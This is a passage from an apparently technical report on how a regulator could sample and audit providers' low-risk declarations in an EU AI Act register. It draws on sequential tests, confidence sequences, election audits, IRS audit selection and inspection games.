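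Once an authority has sampled a register for a few years, it can take that number from its past results. In the first year, the 100 would be a matter of opinion, and a provider or legislator who disagreed with it could reject the bound.

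## Checking in sequence and stopping early

All the bounds so far require the authority to fix the number of checks in advance. An authority that has planned 300 may find no errors in the first 100 and want to stop, or find eight and want to warn legislators at once. It can do either, but it needs a method designed for stopping early instead of the ordinary upper confidence bound.

### Why stopping at a good moment breaks the bound

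Suppose exactly 5% of the declarations on a very long register are wrong. The authority recalculates its 95% bound after every check and stops as soon as the bound is below 5%. If it has found no errors, it stops at check 59. If it has found one by then, it continues and gets another chance to stop at check 93, and so on.

| Check | Errors found so far | Chance of stopping here | Chance of having stopped by now |
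|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 1.1% | 11.7% |

A planned sample of any of these sizes would wrongly pass the register at most 5% of the time. If an authority instead passes the register at the first of these sizes where the results allow it, the risk of a wrong pass is nearly 12% by check 181 and keeps growing with further checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that the error rate for this kind of repeated testing reaches 100% with unlimited data. In a simulation by Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, testing the data 100 times during a two-group study raised the error rate from a nominal 5% to 37.6%. A method designed for repeated testing kept it to 2.2%.

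When an authority reports 59 clean checks, readers cannot tell whether it planned 59 or stopped there because it was the first convenient place. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes the same point about scientific articles, where readers have to know the protocol to detect the problem. An authority should therefore publish its stopping rule before the first check.

The simplest fix is to look only a few times and require stronger evidence at each look. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson, a British medical statistician, explained this to doctors. Ten looks at a clinical trial raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. An authority could plan five looks and accept a 1% risk of a wrong conclusion at each, which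 keeps the total risk at or below 5%. It would then need 90 clean checks instead of 59 to rule out a 5% error rate.

### Wald's test, step by step

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) went further and allowed a decision after every observation. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two error rates chosen in advance. Suppose an authority would be satisfied if 0.5% of the declarations on a register were wrong and alarmed if 2% were, and accepts a 5% risk of mistaking either rate for the other.

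The authority keeps a running score, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable its results are at an error rate of 2% than at 0.5%. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.02/0.005 = 4, and each clean check multiplies it by 0.98/0.995 ≈ 0.985. For a 5% risk of deciding wrongly in each direction, Wald's limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. The authority decides for the higher rate when the score reaches 19, decides for the lower rate when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise draws another declaration.

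With no errors, the score falls below 1/19 after 194 checks. Each error multiplies the score by four, which takes about 91 more clean checks to reverse. Two errors can't bring the score to the upper limit of 19, since they raise it to 16 at most. A third error reaches the limit if it comes by check 82, and a fourth does if it comes by check 175.

These figures assume a very long register. On the register of 3,000, the two rates correspond to 15 and 60 errors, and 188 clean checks are enough.

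| True error rate | Chance of deciding for 0.5% | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | about 335 |
| 1% | 62% | about 490 |
| 2% | 5% | about 250 |

A fixed sample with both risks at 5% takes 523 checks and allows five errors. Checking in sequence takes, on average, a third fewer checks if the register is good and half as many if it is bad. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or smaller risks needs fewer checks on average than this sequential test at either of the two chosen rates.

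The test guarantees very little at rates between the two it is designed to tell apart. If 1% of declarations are wrong, either decision is quite likely, and about a third of runs are still undecided after 523 checks. The average number of checks can even be well above the fixed sample size, as Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026) point out in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, although in this example it stays slightly below. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) describes an alternative that lowers the average in the worst case. To tell a rate of 30% from one of 50%, it needs at most 45.2 observations on average, compared with 50.8 for Wald's test.

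A decision for the lower rate is also evidence only against 2%, and doesn't show that just 0.5% of declarations are wrong. Even if the sample size had been planned in advance, 194 clean checks would only bring the upper bound down to about 1.5%. An authority can shorten the test by choosing two rates that are far apart, since the US defence department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) explains that such rates are easier to distinguish. But more of the plausible rates then fall between the two, where the test gives no guarantee.

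### Betting against an error rate

An authority that wants to publish an upper limit needs a bound that holds at every point during sampling. The modern method, described in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), treats each hypothesis as a betting game in which a player can expect to make money only if the hypothesis is wrong.

A gambler doubts the hypothesis that 5% of declarations on a very long register are wrong, and thinks the share is lower. The gambler starts with €1 and bets before each check that the declaration is right. Odds that are fair under the hypothesis pay a profit of €1 for every €19 staked. A gambler who stakes everything each time has more than €20 after 59 clean checks, but loses it all at the first error. One who stakes 60% each time needs 97 clean checks to pass €20, but keeps 40% of the money after an error and can win back the loss in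 about 30 further clean checks.

In a fair game a gambler's expected wealth never changes, and mathematicians call wealth that behaves this way a *test martingale*. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with €1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If many such gamblers played, each stopping at €20, and more than one in twenty got there, their average wealth would exceed €1, which is impossible in a fair game. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this result *Ville's inequality*.

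Stopping early is safe because the authority can reject the 5% rate, with the usual 5% risk of error, if the gambler reaches €20 at any point. It can also reject higher rates, because the odds would have been worse than fair for the gambler at those rates. Wald's score is itself such a bet, since staking 60% against a rate of 5% gives exactly the likelihood ratio of 2% to 5%.

### From bets to a confidence sequence

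On a real register the fair odds change with every check. If *D* of the 3,000 declarations are wrong and *n* checks have found *e* of them, the chance that the next check finds an error is

(D − e) / (3,000 − n).

The authority can run a separate bet on paper against every possible value of D, from 0 to 3,000, all using the same checks. It crosses out a value once the bet against it reaches €20. The largest value left is its upper confidence bound, which it can update after each check. The series of bounds is a *confidence sequence*. Only one of the 3,001 bets is against the true number of errors, so the chance of ever crossing out that number is at most 5%. The authority may also keep the lowest bound it has reached, even if later checks find more errors.

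The remaining choice is how much to stake. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) start from a guess at how probable each value of D is and update the probabilities after each check. They rule out a value once its probability falls to a twentieth of its starting level. The guess differs from the prior knowledge an authority might count as clean checks in a fixed sample, because a bad guess only widens the bound. A provider who disagrees with the guess therefore has no reason to reject the result.

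| Method, on the register of 3,000 | Clean checks needed to state "at most 5%" |
|---|---|
| Sample size fixed in advance | 58 |
| Confidence sequence, with a guess that averages 2% | 75 |
| Confidence sequence, with all values equally likely | 152 |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest treating all values as equally likely when one has no idea of the truth. This is too cautious for a register, since nobody expects half of the declarations to be wrong, and it doubles the work. The starting guess about the share of wrong declarations has to be recorded before the first check.

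Flexibility loosens the bound when there are errors too. Six errors in a planned sample of 284 gave a bound of 4.0%. With the 2% guess, a confidence sequence gives 5.3% at the same point. But the authority can now continue, and if the next 18 checks are clean, it can state a bound of 5% at check 302. An authority whose planned sample narrowly missed its target could not do this.

Staff will usually work on several declarations at once. This is harmless if they count the results in the order the declarations were drawn. Counting them in order of completion can make the early results look too clean, because clean files close quickly and suspicious ones may stay open for months. If 75 results are clean and six files are still open, the authority has to wait for the six or count them as errors.

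### What election auditors do

Election officials already use these methods. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the *risk-limiting audit* in 2008. Officials announce a winner from a machine count, then draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop when the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot. If the announced winner is wrong, the chance that the audit confirms the result anyway is at most a fixed figure, called the *risk limit*.

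*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) runs such audits with confidence sequences. In a race between Alice and Bob, a ballot for Alice counts as 1, a ballot for Bob as 0 and an invalid one as ½. Alice has won if the average is above ½, so the audit can stop once the lower end of the confidence sequence passes ½. The paper tests this on the hand-counted totals from Canada's 2019 election. In the Waterloo constituency, the audit confirmed the Liberal victory after about 160 of 63,708 ballots.

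The same arithmetic applies to a register, with "at most 5% of declarations are wrong" replacing "Alice won". Checking a declaration most resembles a *ballot comparison* audit, in which officials compare the machine's record of a ballot with the paper. When the margin of victory halves, such an audit needs about twice as many ballots, whereas an audit that reads ballots without comparing them needs about four times as many. Similarly, an authority that halves its bound on wrong declarations needs about twice as many clean checks.

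An election audit starts from a reported outcome and either confirms it or replaces it with the result of a full count. The register of 3,000 declarations has no reported error rate to confirm, so the authority has to choose its own target. If it tries to confirm that at most 5% of declarations are wrong and the true rate is 6%, it will probably go on checking until it has examined much of the register. Election officials can do this because a ballot takes seconds to read, but a declaration may take days to check, and the authority will run out of money first. It can then publish the upper bound it has reached, say 6.8%, which is still valid, but it will have neither confirmed its target nor corrected the register.

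The nearest electoral equivalent is a *risk-limiting tally*, which finds the winner from a sample when no result has been announced. It leaves most ballots unread, so a voter under pressure can plausibly deny having disobeyed. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that a tally needs more ballots than an audit because it must allow for either candidate winning. An authority that only wants an upper limit avoids the larger sample because it can place all its bets in one direction.

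Audits and tallies also differ in how they treat several claims at once, which matters if an authority wants separate results for the eight areas of Annex III. To state that the error rate is at most 5% in every area, the authority can test each area at the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing it. If the statement is false, at least one area has an error rate above 5%, and that area has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. If the authority instead publishes a list of whichever areas pass, each area adds another chance of a wrong listing. It should then allow each area a risk of only 5%/8, or about 0.6%, to keep the risk of any wrong listing within 5%.

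### When the list itself is uncertain

Election auditors also need a sampling frame, called a *ballot manifest*, which lists the number of ballots in each batch. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) warn in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that manifest errors about as large as the winning margin can void an audit's guarantee. The usual remedy is to count every ballot by hand, which they estimate takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

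They propose a faster test. Officials weigh or measure the stacks of paper to get a rough but trustworthy size for each batch, which they use to rule out gross errors in the voting machines' precise but untrustworthy counts. Then they draw some batches at random, count those exactly, and add the remaining uncertainty about the list to the audit's risk limit. In their model of California with a 3% margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster.

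The warning applies equally to registers. Suppose an authority has shown that at most 75 of the 3,000 declarations are wrong, or 2.5%, but another 90 exempt systems are missing from the list. If all 90 are in fact high-risk, the bound more than doubles to 5.3% of all 3,090 systems, even though only about 3% were missing from the list.

The remedy is harder to copy for exempt AI systems because it needs a rough total from a source independent of the list. Election officials can estimate that total from the stacks of paper ballots and the number of voters who signed in. No such total exists for exempt AI systems, and asking randomly chosen companies about all their AI products would only partly make up for its absence.

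### Keeping the bound current

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume a fixed list, but a register keeps changing. Suppose an authority establishes, from a copy of the register taken in January, that at most 100 of 3,000 declarations are wrong. By July, providers have added 500 more. The January checks provide no information about these, so up to 600 of the 3,500 declarations, or 17%, could be wrong.

The authority should treat the new entries as a second register. If it checks 100 of the 500 at random and finds no errors, it can state that at most 19 are wrong, at a risk of 1.25%. If the January bound has a risk of 2.5%, the authority can add the two bounds and state that at most 119 of the 3,500 entries are wrong, or 3.4%, at a combined risk of 3.75%. That leaves 1.25% of the 5% total for later batches. If the authority halves the risk each time, to 0.625%, then 0.3125%, the total never exceeds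 5%, but each new batch needs more checks than the last for the same bound.

Systems leaving the market can also raise the possible error rate. If 500 leave and all of them were correctly declared, the 100 possible errors make up 4% of the remaining 2,500.

Changes to existing systems are the hardest to deal with, because they can make a correct declaration wrong without changing its entry in the register. When the authority learns of a change, it can move the entry to the next batch of new ones. Other changes go unnoticed, so old checks become less reliable and the authority eventually has to draw a fresh sample from the whole register. If it does this every year, and each year's bound has a 5% risk of being too low, the chance that at least one of ten bounds is too low can reach about 40%. The authority should state whether its 95% confidence level applies to each year's bound or to all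 of them together.

Statisticians have also extended confidence sequences to quantities that change over time. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) requires each interval to contain the value at that time, such as a treatment effect that varies during an experiment. An authority would have to adapt the method, and would still need recent checks of old entries to learn how many had become wrong.

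Between fresh samples, a variant of Wald's test can show that a register is getting worse. Ewan Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed it in 1954 for factory production. The authority keeps the same score, multiplying by 4 for an error and by 0.985 for a clean check, but never lets it fall below 1, so a long run of clean checks cannot hide a later decline. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 19, which always happens if three errors fall within 82 consecutive checks. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a false alarm occurs about once in 3,400 checks. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm comes after about 200 checks on average. An authority that makes 300 random checks a year would therefore get a false alarm roughly once every eleven years and take about eight months on average to notice a rise to 2%.

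## Choosing which systems to check: risk scores and random selection

If 60 of the 3,000 declarations are wrong, an authority that makes 300 random checks finds about six and leaves about 54 misclassified systems in use. Its staff would probably find more by starting with the declarations that look suspicious. They can estimate how likely each declaration is to be wrong before checking it, and rank the declarations by this *risk score*. Checking only the declarations with the highest scores catches more errors, but it provides no evidence about those with low scores.

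### Finding errors and limiting their number

Suppose a score flags 300 declarations, and 45 of the 60 errors are among them. The other 15 are among the 2,700 unflagged declarations. The authority can carry out 300 checks and, as before, a check always reveals an error if there is one.

| Plan | Errors found on average | Upper limit on wrong declarations, given a typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 drawn at random from the whole register | 6 | 114 (3.8%) |
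| All 300 flagged declarations | 45 | 2,745 (91.5%) |
| 200 drawn from the flagged group, 100 from the rest | about 31 | 150 (5.0%) |

The second plan finds the most errors but gives the least evidence about the total number. It checks none of the 2,700 unflagged declarations. It is very implausible that all of them are wrong, but to set a lower maximum, the authority has to assume that the score works, which these checks cannot test. The plan would have found the same 45 errors if the unflagged group had contained another 500.

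Suppose the mixed plan's 100 random checks outside the flagged group find no errors. The authority can then be 95% confident that the unflagged group contains at most 78 errors, although the true number is 15. The 30 or so errors found in the flagged group do not lower that limit. A limit for the whole register must also allow for the 100 flagged declarations the authority did not check. If it splits the 5% risk of being wrong equally between the groups, the limits are 95 errors in the unflagged group and 55 in the flagged group, or 150 in total.

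Even this depends on some luck, because if 15 of the 2,700 declarations are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors only 57% of the time. A single error would raise the limit to about 200. If the authority could make 400 checks, it could examine all 300 flagged declarations and 100 others. If those 100 contained no errors, the limit would be 45 + 78 = 123 wrong declarations, or 4.1%.

### Weighting what the checks find

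*Stratification* means dividing a list into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. The Australian auditing standards board (AUASB) notes in its definition that auditors often group items by monetary value. The groups here are the flagged and unflagged declarations.

The mixed plan finds about 30 errors in 300 checks, but a false omission rate of 10% would be five times too high, because most of the checks went to suspicious declarations. In 1952 the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published a general correction, which counts each error found as 1 divided by its inclusion probability:

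estimated number of errors = sum of 1/pᵢ over the errors found.

A flagged declaration has a 200/300 chance of selection, so each error found in that group counts as 1.5 in the estimated total. An unflagged one has a 100/2,700 chance, so each error found there counts as 27. If the authority finds 30 errors in the flagged group and none in the unflagged group, it estimates 30 × 1.5 = 45 errors in total. One error in the unflagged group would raise the estimate to 72, and two would raise it to 99.

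None of these is 60, but over many draws they average 60. An unflagged error appears in one sample out of 27 and counts 27 times when it does, so it contributes 1 on average. The method fails for a declaration that has no chance of selection, because an error that never appears in a sample can't be weighted.

The mixed plan estimates the total slightly better than 300 random checks, with a typical sampling error of about 20 wrong declarations instead of 23, and it finds five times as many wrong declarations. If the authority reversed the split, with 100 checks in the flagged group and 200 outside it, the typical sampling error would fall to 16, but the authority would find only about 16 wrong declarations. Most of the uncertainty is in the large unflagged group, so an authority that wants the best estimate should do most of its checks there.

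A bad score makes the estimate less precise without making it biased. If the flags were no better than chance, the mixed plan's typical error would rise to 37, because most wrongly declared systems would be unflagged and each one found would count 27 times. The authority can limit this by setting a minimum inclusion probability. With a minimum of 5%, no wrongly declared system counts more than 20 times.

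The regulator also has to set the selection probabilities before the draw and keep a record of them. If staff add a declaration because of a complaint, they should check it but leave it out of the sample unless the draw also selects it.

### Sampling in proportion to size or harm

Auditors who test amounts in a company's accounts often use *monetary unit sampling*. They treat every euro as a separate item, draw euros at random, and check the invoice each one belongs to. An invoice for €10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one for €1,000. According to a recital in an EU regulation on their sampling methods, auditors of EU regional and other funds have used both this kind of selection and equal-chance selection since the 2007–2013 budget period.

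An authority can do the same with the people an AI system affects. In an earlier example, one misclassified CV-screening tool affected 500,000 people, while each of the other 2,999 systems affected 1,000. An equal-chance sample of 300 declarations has a 10% chance of including that tool. If the authority instead draws 300 of the 3,499,000 affected people at random, about 43 of them will be people whose CVs the tool screens, and the authority needs to check the tool only once. About five more will be affected by one of the 59 smaller misclassified systems. The estimated harm-weighted rate is then about 48/300, or 16%, which matches the true rate, and the authority checks only about 250 systems.

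If the systems affecting all 300 people turned out to be correctly declared, the authority could say that at most 1% of affected people face a misclassified system. More than 1% of declarations could still be wrong, since many of the wrong ones could be for tools with few users.

The authority would have to estimate the number of people affected from sales figures or the provider's website. Rough estimates are enough to set selection probabilities, because each finding is weighted by the probability the authority used. But the authority needs reliable numbers to calculate the harm-weighted rate.

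### How the IRS separates measuring from catching

The IRS runs its random and targeted tax audits as separate programmes. "Operational" audits go to returns that a score, a rule or an official has picked out, and usually cover a few items. "Research" audits go to a stratified random sample and examine almost every line. Research audits made up about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

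The research audits also improve the targeting. The IRS uses them to build a scoring formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, which compares the features of accurate and inaccurate returns. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023) tells staff that audits with no adjustments are "just as important" as those with large ones, since the formula needs correct returns for comparison. An authority could also train its score on random checks, but collecting enough examples would take time. At an error rate of 2%, 300 random checks would yield only about six wrong declarations.

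Random audits are easy to cut when budgets are tight. According to GAO, the IRS's research sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016, which the IRS attributed to declining resources. For tax year 2019, the agency tested a new design that uses machine learning, which has since replaced the old one. The models score every return for the risk and likely size of an error. The IRS then draws 1,500 returns at random from groups that cover the whole population, and selects another 2,500 that are likely to lead to a large change in tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall estimate more uncertain. The smaller samples also provide less detail, because they include fewer than 500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, compared with more than 2,500 in the old samples.

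The results of random audits become less useful as they age. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS's projection of unpaid tax for 2022 still relied on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that its next update, due in autumn 2025, was late.

Without random audits it is also hard to tell whether a score works. Some of the agency's newer selection models learn how the lines of a tax return normally relate to one another, rather than learning from past audits, and flag returns that depart from the pattern. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the IRS had no process for showing that these models beat the methods they replaced. An authority opening its first register could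 use a similar approach without any past checks to learn from, but an unusual declaration may be correct, and forty wrong ones copied from the same template will look normal.

The usual measure of how well audits are selected is the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that lead to no adjustment. In another report, GAO criticises the IRS for relying mainly on this rate to judge the automated system it uses to select many EITC audits. The rate counts false alarms but not missed errors, so a score that flagged only ten obvious errors and missed 50 others would have a no-change rate of zero.

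### Combining the two in one sample

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure how much goes unpaid. Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, has five steps.

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
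2. A formula turns the predictions into risk weights. A single setting determines how strongly the weights favour high predictions. At one extreme they are almost equal, which amounts to random selection.
3. The method groups returns with similar weights.
4. It repeatedly picks a group, favouring those with a higher average weight, and then draws a return from that group at random.
5. After the audits, it estimates the total with Horvitz–Thompson weights.

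Henderson and colleagues tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as the whole population. Each year, a selection method could "audit" 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using about 500 pieces of information on each. Results arrived a year late, as they would for a real agency, so the method selected entirely at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random subsets of the data.

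| Selection method | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting 1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting 2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

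Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, though the difference from Adaptive Bin Sampling was within the margin of error. But auditing only those returns means estimating the rest from the model, and these estimates were off by 16% on average. They also varied little, so they look precise while being consistently wrong.

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and its estimates of the total were almost right on average, though a single year's estimate could be far off. By the usual rule that precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 600 audits under setting 2 gave an estimate about as precise as 216 random audits would. That loss of precision is reasonable in exchange for tripling the tax found, but an agency that published only one estimate might not accept it.

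The method would probably work less well for AI declarations than it did for tax audits. Almost half of the random tax audits found errors of at least $200, so even the two years of random audits gave the model hundreds of errors to learn from. On a register with an error rate of 2%, 600 random checks a year would provide only 24 errors in two years. Tax adjustments also range from a few dollars to very large sums, so finding the largest ones increases revenue far more than it increases the number of errors found.

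### Using predictions that may be wrong

Henderson and colleagues fix the number of audits each year. An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough needs a confidence sequence, which stays valid whenever checking stops. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) show how to build one when an AI system has predicted which transactions in a company's accounts are misstated. They assume the auditor does not know how accurate the predictions are, since a system that did well on other companies may fail on this one.

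An auditor can select transactions with probability proportional to their value times their predicted error. In simulations where every prediction was within 10% of the truth, this needed fewer audits than selection by value alone. But a transaction with a predicted error near zero is almost never drawn, and if one is drawn and does contain an error, it has a very large effect on the estimate. The bets used to build the confidence sequence must be small enough to allow for this. Unless the auditor can guarantee a limit on how wrong the predictions are, the bets become tiny and the interval hardly shrinks.

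Shekhar and colleagues' other option uses the predictions to correct for chance imbalances in the sample, without changing how it is drawn. Suppose an authority checks 300 of the 3,000 declarations at random and finds seven errors. A tenth of the register is flagged, so a sample of 300 would contain about 30 flagged declarations on average, but this one contains 36. About 15% of flagged declarations are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the others, so the six extra flagged ones account for about 0.9 of the seven errors, and the corrected count is 6.1. Statisticians call a score used this way a *control variate*.

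In practice the authority would not know the 15% and the 0.6%, so it would estimate the size of the correction from the checks already made and set it before the next draw. Under random selection, the gap between the drawn system's score and the expected score averages zero, whether or not the score predicts errors. Adding a multiple of this gap therefore keeps the bets fair and the bound valid. If the score is unrelated to the errors, the estimated correction shrinks towards zero, and using the score does almost no harm.

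The simulations used 200 transactions, 40 of them large. Mostly accurate predictions reduced the number of audits considerably, but the reduction shrank as the researchers added more noise.

On the AI register, the correction would improve the estimate only about as much as 30 extra random checks. The flagged group contains three quarters of the errors, but 85% of the flagged declarations are correct, so the correlation between being flagged and being wrong is only about 0.3. Drawing 100 flagged and 200 unflagged declarations instead would improve the estimate as much as 250 extra random checks. An authority with a reasonably good score should therefore use it to set the inclusion probabilities, with a minimum for every declaration. Control variates are better suited to a score the authority has no reason to trust yet.

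### What could feed a score for AI declarations

A risk score could start from the stated purpose and the claimed exemption condition in each register entry. For example, a CV tool that "prepares" an assessment probably deserves a closer look than one that converts file formats. The authority could add information from complaints, job advertisements that mention the tool, and the provider's website.

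Language models can read all this text quickly. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* provides the best available figures on how well they classify it. The benchmark contains 339 short descriptions of AI systems: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 "limited" risk and 99 minimal risk. A small open model, given the relevant articles of the AI Act, classified each system. For the high-risk class, it had a recall of 0.88 and a *precision* of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the systems it called high-risk had that label.

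Precision would be much lower on a register, because high-risk systems are much rarer there. In the benchmark, 86 of the 339 descriptions are high-risk, and the figures imply that the model found about 76 of them and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 253. At the same rates, it would flag 53 of the 60 wrong declarations on the register and about 200 of the 2,940 correct ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. That would still be an excellent risk score, slightly better than the invented one that finds 45 errors among 300 flags.

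Systems in a real register would be harder to classify than those in the benchmark. Another language model wrote the benchmark's descriptions to fit a given class, so a high-risk description tends to contain the features that make a system high-risk. A provider that declares its system low-risk has an incentive to leave those features out. The prompts for the high-risk descriptions also followed the Act's exceptions, so the benchmark probably has few of the borderline cases that would make up much of a register of exempt systems.

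Some of the labels are doubtful too. The creators mention a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which is labelled high-risk but might be prohibited. They checked the descriptions as far as they could, and say legal experts still need to validate them.

The model did worst on minimal-risk systems, classifying only 29% of their descriptions correctly and putting many of the others in the "limited" class. That mistake would not matter for a register of low-risk declarations, since neither class is high-risk, but it suggests that the model tends to overestimate risk when the Act gives little guidance. Stronger models would probably do better on the same descriptions, but a provider that learns how the score works can write its description to get a lower one.

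The authority can measure how well its score works on its own register by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged declarations. In the mixed plan, 200 checks would give it a fairly precise estimate of the share of flags that are correct. It would learn much less about the errors the score misses, because it would expect to find only one in every 180 unflagged declarations it checks.

### Who bears the burden of checks

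Critics object that random tax audits burden people who have done nothing wrong, but when errors are rare, checks based on even a good risk score also fall mostly on honest people. On the register, 294 of 300 providers selected at random would, on average, have declared their systems correctly, compared with 255 of 300 if the authority checked all the flagged declarations instead. The difference was larger in Henderson and colleagues' tax data, where 53% of random audits and about 38% of targeted ones found less than $200.

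An authority can further reduce the burden on honest providers by making the first check light. The IRS tells its research staff to confirm what they can from data the agency already holds before they contact the taxpayer. An authority checking AI systems can start by requesting the assessment that the provider already had to write. Only providers with inadequate assessments then need to go through interviews or tests.

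Targeting can unintentionally distribute the burden of checks unfairly. Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, although the selection process does not use race.

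Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the EITC, and much of it came from what the score was designed to detect. The IRS concentrated on wrongly claimed credits, which often involve a child who does not meet the rules. The researchers simulated selection with different aims while keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at about 1.45%.

| How EITC claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
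|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the aim reversed the disparity, because the largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Prediction errors also contributed to the original disparity. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would still have led to audits of 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of other claimants, but the actual gap was wider.

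Cost may explain some of the preference for credit errors. An audit cost the IRS about $370 for an EITC return with substantial business income and about $23 for any other EITC return. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that pursuing all underpayment would raise the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold, but would detect more than enough extra tax to cover that cost. A shortage of staff for difficult cases has similar effects elsewhere in the system. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of examiners who do in-person audits fell by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019. The IRS uses these audits more for people with higher incomes.

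An AI authority could make the same mistake by training its risk score on the errors that are cheapest to prove. It would then tend to check small firms with careless paperwork rather than large vendors whose lawyers wrote the assessment, even if the vendors' systems affected far more people. If the score instead predicted how many people were wrongly left without protection, the authority would check different providers, and the checks would probably cost more.

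Random selection spreads the burden evenly, and it also made the problem visible. Targeted audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine, so they cannot show what targeting audits differently would have found. Elzayn and colleagues could run their simulations because they had the results of nearly 72,000 random audits. An authority that made 300 random checks a year and found six errors would need many years of results to compare small providers with large ones in the same way.

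## Providers who misreport on purpose: inspection as a game

The methods described so far treat wrong declarations as fixed, but a provider that misreports on purpose can react to the checks. It can estimate its risk of being caught, word its declaration to attract less attention, or keep its system off the register. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a branch for such problems. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) trace this branch to arms control in the 1960s and treat inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing.

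### The check rate that makes lying unprofitable

Suppose a provider knows its system is high-risk, and that this classification would cost it *c*, including compliance work, delay and lost customers. If it declares the system low-risk anyway, the authority checks the declaration with probability *q*, and a check detects the lie with probability *s*, its sensitivity. If caught, the provider pays a fine *F* and must still comply, so it loses *F* + *c*.

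Honesty costs c. A lie costs q × s × (F + c) on average. Lying stops paying once

q ≥ c / (s × (F + c)).

Suppose c is €300,000 and s is 70%. With a fine of €1 million, the authority has to check 33% of the 3,000 declarations on the register, or about 990. With a fine of €5 million, it has to check 8%, or 243.

| Fine | Check rate needed if s = 70% | Check rate needed if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | 71% | impossible |
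| €1 million | 33% | impossible |
| €5 million | 8% | 28% |

"Impossible" means that lying would be profitable even if the authority checked every declaration. The 20% is the share of deliberate errors that a document check caught in an earlier example, so document checks alone may deter nobody unless fines are very high. The €300,000 row matters for small firms because that is the maximum legal fine for a firm with a turnover of €10 million.

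The result also depends heavily on c, which nobody has measured for exempt systems. If c were only €14,500, the top of the Commission's 2021 estimates for compliance and verification together, a 2% check rate would be enough with a €1 million fine.

F is the fine a provider expects, which may be far below the maximum. If a provider can pass off a deliberate misreport as an honest mistake and correct it by the authority's deadline, F is zero, and a provider that is caught pays only c, which it would have paid anyway. No check rate deters that provider, so the authority needs evidence of intent as well as of error.

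### When neither side knows what the other will do

An authority also has to want to check as often as the formula requires. Suppose a check costs it €7,000 and it values stopping one misclassified system at €500,000. If 2% of declarations are wrong, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × €500,000 = €7,000 on average, which equals its cost. The authority gains by checking more when the share of wrong declarations is above 2%, and by checking less when it is below.

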